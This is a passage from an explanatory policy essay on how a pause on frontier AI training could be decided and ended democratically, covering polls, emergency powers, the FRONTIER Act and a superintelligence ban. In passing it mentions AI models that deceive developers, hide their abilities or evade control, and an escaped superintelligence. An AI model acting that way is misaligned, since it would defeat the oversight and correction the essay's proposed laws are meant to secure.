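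Pause advocates reply that moderation has already failed. California's 2024 AI safety bill would have applied only to very large models, and mostly required safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protection. Leading AI companies fought it anyway, and the governor vetoed it. Advocates argue that if companies resist mild rules as hard as strict ones, there is nothing to gain by asking for less, and that a serious campaign for a pause could make audits look like a compromise. They also see the mixed coalition as a strength, since people who worry about the power of a few billionaires have good reason to want public control over AI.

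Later events support both sides. Leicht said that no moderates wanted a milder form of a pause, but in September Amodei proposed one and several rival chief executives agreed with him. Campaigning against data centres also won elections, even in Texas. But Leicht's prediction about what the coalition would want has held up well so far. The rules voters passed in November deal with electricity, land and public hearings, and would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model in a neighbouring state.

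His point about the Senate also stands. Even if all 54 Democrats voted for a pause, they would need six Republicans under the present rules, and overriding a veto from Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. The advocates' best answer is that another serious incident could change those numbers quickly. Leicht would say that politicians are most likely to pass the wrong kind of pause after such an incident.

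### What the public has and has not authorised

On this evidence, only a minority of Americans would probably oppose a short pause on frontier training, at least at first. The most likely opponents are the 35 percent who told AP-NORC that AI was moving at about the right speed or too slowly. Majority support for a long pause is less certain, because its drawbacks would grow and its opponents would have years to point them out.

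Public support is clearest for rules that keep AI under human control, which most Americans in both parties want. A majority also seems to oppose building superintelligence before anyone can show that it is safe. That majority may not support a law that defines superintelligence much more broadly, and very few Americans want to stop AI. Nobody yet knows whether most would accept a pause that China refused to join.

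Presidential action has the weakest backing. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and only 11 percent the president. By October 2026, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Many of them presumably think he is doing too little, but a president with that rating would struggle to persuade the public that a sudden halt by decree was necessary.

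If a fair procedure is enough for legitimacy, Congress doesn't need a mandate from opinion polls to pass or reject a pause, but public support would affect how long a pause lasted. A pause's sponsors would therefore benefit from openly debating delayed medicines, prison sentences and China before the vote, while they can still find out whether their majority would hold.

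## How a pause could be decided quickly without suspending democracy

An open debate about the drawbacks of a pause takes months, and a dangerous training run might finish before the debate ends. A legislature can instead hold the debate in advance and pass a law that sets out who may stop the work, on what evidence and for how long. Officials can then act within hours under rules that elected representatives have approved.

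### Stopping powers granted in advance

American law already lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issue orders immediately when it decides that an emergency threatens air safety. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the model's second crash in less than five months. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the model on 13 March without a vote in Congress. Few people would call that a suspension of democracy, because Congress had created the power and could withdraw it.

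The grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the flight-control software and the FAA had approved new pilot training. In January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. About three weeks later, it cleared them to return after inspections. How long each grounding lasted depended on the repair.

The 2019 case also shows how such a power can fail. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did, and European regulators one day before, while the FAA still insisted it had no grounds to act. The FAA had earlier left much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. The power to order a halt does little good if the official who holds it trusts the company too much, or answers to a president who does not want it used. An AI regulator would also face the difficulty that nobody may know how to repair a model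 that deceives its developers, whereas Boeing's engineers could work out what was wrong with the aircraft.

A president who acts without such a law may soon lose in court. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, largely because Congress had not authorized the seizure. A halt to AI training under a clear statute would be much more likely to survive such a challenge.

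### Sunset clauses and court review

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters have to make their case again. Most of Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 was set to expire after two years, and the Act gave the House of Commons a vote every six months on its temporary powers. A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI systems and end it after seven years unless Congress renewed it (BillTrack50, 2025). Seven years may suit a testing programme but would be a long time to leave a pause in place without a vote.

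An expiry date is a weak limit if the executive can extend it alone. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president gives notice that it will continue. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than forty years. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did twice in 2019 over his border wall.

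A sunset clause makes legislators decide again whether to keep a law, but they may renew it out of habit, without thinking hard about it, or make it permanent. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

A court can end an unlawful order before it expires. The judge asks whether the official followed the statute and had evidence for the decision, and can examine dangerous details in a closed session. Jeremy Waldron's complaint that judges replace the voters' judgement with their own has less force here, because the judge is holding an official to limits set by the legislature. But few judges can tell whether a test of a frontier model was any good. American courts usually ask whether an agency reasoned sensibly from its evidence, so a careful official who is wrong about the danger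 will often win.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, wanted a limit that tightens with time. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which he wrote about terrorism, he proposed that the executive should be able to act alone only until the legislature can meet and decide, which should take about a week if it is already in session. After that, each extension needs a larger share of the votes:

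| Stage of the emergency | Share of votes needed | Votes in a 100-seat senate |
|---|---|---|
| First two months or so | A majority | 51 |
| Next two months | 60% | 60 |
| Following two months | 70% | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 80 |

After about six months, 21 senators could end the emergency. Ackerman reasoned that a frightened majority will keep approving special powers long after the need has passed, and that presidents will hesitate to ask for an extension they might lose. If the president ordered a pause in 2027, the 54 Democratic senators could approve the first stage alone, but they would need 26 Republicans to approve the last.

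Ackerman's rule violates May's condition of neutrality, because it favours those who want to end the emergency. If 79 senators believed that a model was still dangerous, the other 21 could stop the president from using emergency powers against it. This matters less for an AI pause than for the powers Ackerman had in mind, such as detaining suspects without the usual evidence, which an ordinary law might not be able to authorise. A pause on training needs no such exception, so the 79 senators could pass it as a statute while the emergency was running out. The rising majorities required to extend the emergency would move a long pause from emergency law into ordinary law, where Lazar and Wallace think it belongs.

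South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, parliament can extend it the first time by a majority, and every later extension needs 60 percent. But during COVID-19 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under a different law, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in parliament. It lasted just over two years. Strict limits on an emergency power will not restrain a government that can use another law with weaker limits.

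### Citizens' assemblies with real authority

Most citizens' assemblies hear evidence and then only give advice. In 2004 British Columbia gave its assembly more authority by promising to put the assembly's proposal for a new electoral system directly to the voters. The assembly had 160 ordinary members and a chair, and worked for most of a year. In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7 percent of voters approved the proposal, but the government had set the threshold for passage at 60 percent, so the old system stayed.

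An assembly that takes a year to decide cannot stop a training run in time, but it could review a pause that officials had already ordered. A government could choose the members in advance, as courts do with jurors, and brief them before any emergency. The law could then let them force a vote in the legislature or call a referendum on whether to continue the pause. Politicians could not ignore the result, but elected representatives or voters would still make the final decision, which avoids the objection that 150 people might overrule millions.

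There is also a statistical reason to let somebody else make the final decision. Suppose 52 percent of the public would support a longer pause after hearing the evidence. A random group of 150 people would, by chance, fail to produce a majority for it about one time in three. A vote of 78 to 72 would therefore be very weak evidence of informed public opinion, though a vote of 120 to 30 would be strong evidence.

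### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bills before Congress use only some of these devices. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) would itself halt training above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules, so no official would have to find that a particular model was dangerous.

The definition of superintelligence has improved since the sponsors' first summary, which included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill as introduced covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This makes it harder for a company to claim that the ban covers products already on sale. The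 second half of the definition is still broad, since experts will disagree about whether a given system could do either.

After the pause, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system to be modified, disabled or disconnected from the internet. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation, assets and intellectual property. The sponsors compare the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

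The new secretary would gain considerable discretion over the threshold, which The Standard reports she would adjust every year. A secretary who disliked the pause might try to raise the threshold until the pause covered hardly any models, and one who wanted a stricter pause might lower it until university laboratories had to stop. Congress could prevent both by setting a range for the threshold or requiring its own approval for large changes.

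### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is closer to the aviation model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

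An order would go through these stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. She must first let the developer respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. She has to share the information she relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
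3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and her reasons.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. She may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that moment.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger is no longer imminent. If a developer asks her to lift an order, she must answer within 14 days. She must send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, though she may remove dangerous details if she explains why.

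This procedure is careful and meets most of Mittiga's conditions for emergency measures. Its weakest part is outside oversight. The secretary may have chosen the officer who conducts the hearing, and except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one exists, so a developer could wait 45 days for a judge. The court could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The secretary can also renew a final order as often as the facts allow. Three renewals would extend a halt beyond a year without a vote in Congress, whereas Ackerman's rule would by then require an 80 percent majority. Requiring a vote at the second renewal would fix this without slowing the first response.

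The bill would also bind the president, whom it names explicitly. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's section on emergency orders. The bill would make any other such restriction unenforceable. The president in the referendum case therefore could not avoid the deadlines and findings by relying on an old statute, as South Africa's government could with its disaster law. But the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the government's own AI projects could probably continue.

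An order covers named developers and models, not the whole industry. The secretary could halt several companies only by making findings about each one's models. This works for a defect in one system, or in several that share a design. If the danger comes from the whole field moving too fast, she would have to show that every training run posed an imminent danger, which is probably impossible.

Officials may also raise the threshold by regulation but may not lower it. Better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model could eventually need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the secretary could not stop it until Congress changed the law.

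The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, calls the emergency authority unique, but critics doubt that it would work well. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers must report a loss of control even if it did no harm, but the government can act only on large dangers. An incident like the Hugging Face attack would have to be reported, yet that attack did so little damage that the secretary could stop the model only by predicting something much worse. Another post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, says the bill does too little to set up that office. A secretary with too few technical staff would have to rely on the companies' own accounts, as the FAA relied on Boeing.

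The AI Kill Switch Act, which two other representatives introduced at the same time, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a requirement that developers remain able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. This would complement the FRONTIER Act, because an order to stop is useless if the company cannot carry it out. But Congress would have to reconcile the two stopping powers, since the FRONTIER Act describes its own as the only one.

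### The data centre moratorium and the European Union's powers

Sanders had tried a less direct method in March 2026. His bill, S. 4214, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Companies could keep training models in existing data centres, so the bill would slow future AI development but would not immediately stop a dangerous training run.

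A critique in the socialist magazine Jacobin argued that a moratorium is no substitute for democratic governance. The objection fits this bill well, because the bill would halt construction without settling who should control AI afterwards, and Congress could leave that question unanswered for years. Supporters can reply that the halt would give companies a reason to want the question settled. However, people who simply dislike data centres would have a reason to keep it unsettled.

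Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to restrict models. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could not stop a company in California from training a dangerous model.

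| | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | Appeal | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | No finding about a particular model | Pause until the department is staffed and has set rules; ban on superintelligence permanent | Challenge to the law in court | The department, by meeting the conditions; Congress, by repeal |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Hearing, then federal court in Washington | The secretary or a court; Congress, by a new law |
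| Data centre moratorium | Congress | No finding about a particular site | Until Congress passes a safety law | Challenge to the law in court | Congress |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Restriction must be necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | EU courts | The Commission or a court |

Only the European power was in force in December 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was still in committee in November, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had described it as unlikely to pass when it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. All the American bills expire when the present Congress ends in early January. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and planned to reintroduce his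 bill in the next Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). His declaration has no legal effect. He was asking legislators to pass a law, as critics of emergency rule recommend.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026), but Trump could still veto a pause. The Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to get a license before releasing new models, which one of Trump's executive orders rules out. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because it has sponsors from both parties and would leave the power to order a stop with Trump's own commerce secretary. Because the secretary answers to Trump, that power might go unused even if the bill passes.

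### Who can end a pause

Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, the choice of whether to give a pause an expiry date also decides which minority can block the majority. If the pause expires after a year and 55 senators want to renew it, the other 45 can block the renewal and the pause ends. If the law has no expiry date and 55 senators want to repeal it, the other 45 can block the repeal and the pause continues.

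Congress could avoid this by guaranteeing a final vote by simple majority. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already lets 51 senators reject a recent regulation without a filibuster. The president could still veto the result in either case.

The conditions for lifting a pause can also give a small group a veto. The Future of Life Institute's campaign statement did not have to specify who would measure scientific consensus or public support, but a law with the same conditions would have to. Suppose Congress appointed a panel of 20 experts and required 18 of them to agree that development was safe. Any three could then keep the prohibition in place. If four in five experts in the field were convinced, a panel drawn at random from the field would reach 18 votes only about one time in five.

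An expert panel should answer a narrow technical question, such as whether independent testers can reliably detect a model that hides its abilities, and leave the decision about acceptable risk to the legislature. Some people will welcome a rule that lets a minority of the panel block development, since few people would drive over a bridge if a fifth of the engineers who inspected it thought it would collapse. But a panel member may object for reasons other than safety, for example because she thinks superintelligence would make human work pointless. The rule would then let her impose a view about the good life that voters never adopted.

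The Sanders and Casar bill has the opposite fault, because its conditions for ending the pause are a poor measure of how dangerous the models are. A department could be fully staffed and have rules in place before anyone knew how to control the next generation of models. A better condition would name the tests a developer must pass, require officials to publish the results, and force a vote in Congress by a fixed date whatever the results. The FRONTIER Act comes closer by requiring each order to state the conditions for rescinding it, though the secretary writes those conditions.

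### Whether to bind later majorities

If Congress passed a permanent ban on superintelligence as an ordinary law, a later Congress could repeal it. The Supreme Court recognised in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature can generally repeal what another has passed. In a statute, "permanent" means only that the law has no expiry date. Binding later majorities more firmly, which lawyers call entrenchment, would require a constitutional amendment, approved by two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states.

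The strongest argument for entrenching a ban is that an escaped superintelligence would restrict later majorities far more than any amendment could. Entrenchment would then protect later voters' freedom to choose, much as constitutions that forbid the abolition of elections do. Supporters also fear that a majority that keeps the ban for ten years might lift it during a single recession or war scare. The social theorist Jon Elster compared binding oneself in advance to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A foreign government will also more readily stop its own work if the next American election cannot reverse the agreement.

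Elster later became more doubtful about applying the Ulysses comparison to constitutions, because the people who write them mostly bind others. Waldron objects that Ulysses knew in advance that his later judgement would be wrong, whereas citizens who disagree about AI do not know that about theirs. An entrenched ban would bind a future majority that wants to lift it, whether that majority has succumbed to temptation or has learned that the danger was smaller than people feared in 2026.

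Thomas Jefferson objected more generally, in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, that the earth belongs to the living and no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from the work of earlier ones, and that laws which kept expiring would cause uncertainty and conflict. Both arguments apply to a ban on superintelligence. Future people might be grateful for it, but patients in 2050 would have to live with a decision they had no part in, and a third of either chamber could stop them from changing it.

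The United States has entrenched a ban on a product before. The Eighteenth Amendment prohibited the manufacture and sale of alcohol from January 1920 until the states completed its repeal in December 1933. Entrenching the ban probably delayed its end, but did not prevent repeal once most people had turned against it. Congress had already loosened the ban by legalising weak beer, which it could do because the amendment forbade "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. An amendment against superintelligence could be weakened in the same way, because legislators who wanted to permit a system could define "superintelligence" more narrowly.

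Sweden's parliament can normally amend the constitution by a simple majority, but it must vote twice, with a general election in between. This slows a majority down without giving a minority a lasting veto. If lifting a ban on superintelligence required the same two votes, voters could remove legislators who wanted to lift it, but a majority that survived the election could still lift the ban. In the United States, making this rule binding would require a constitutional amendment, and the wait between votes could last up to two years. That delay would be reasonable before an irreversible step, but it would be hard to justify to a dying patient if the evidence of safety were already good.
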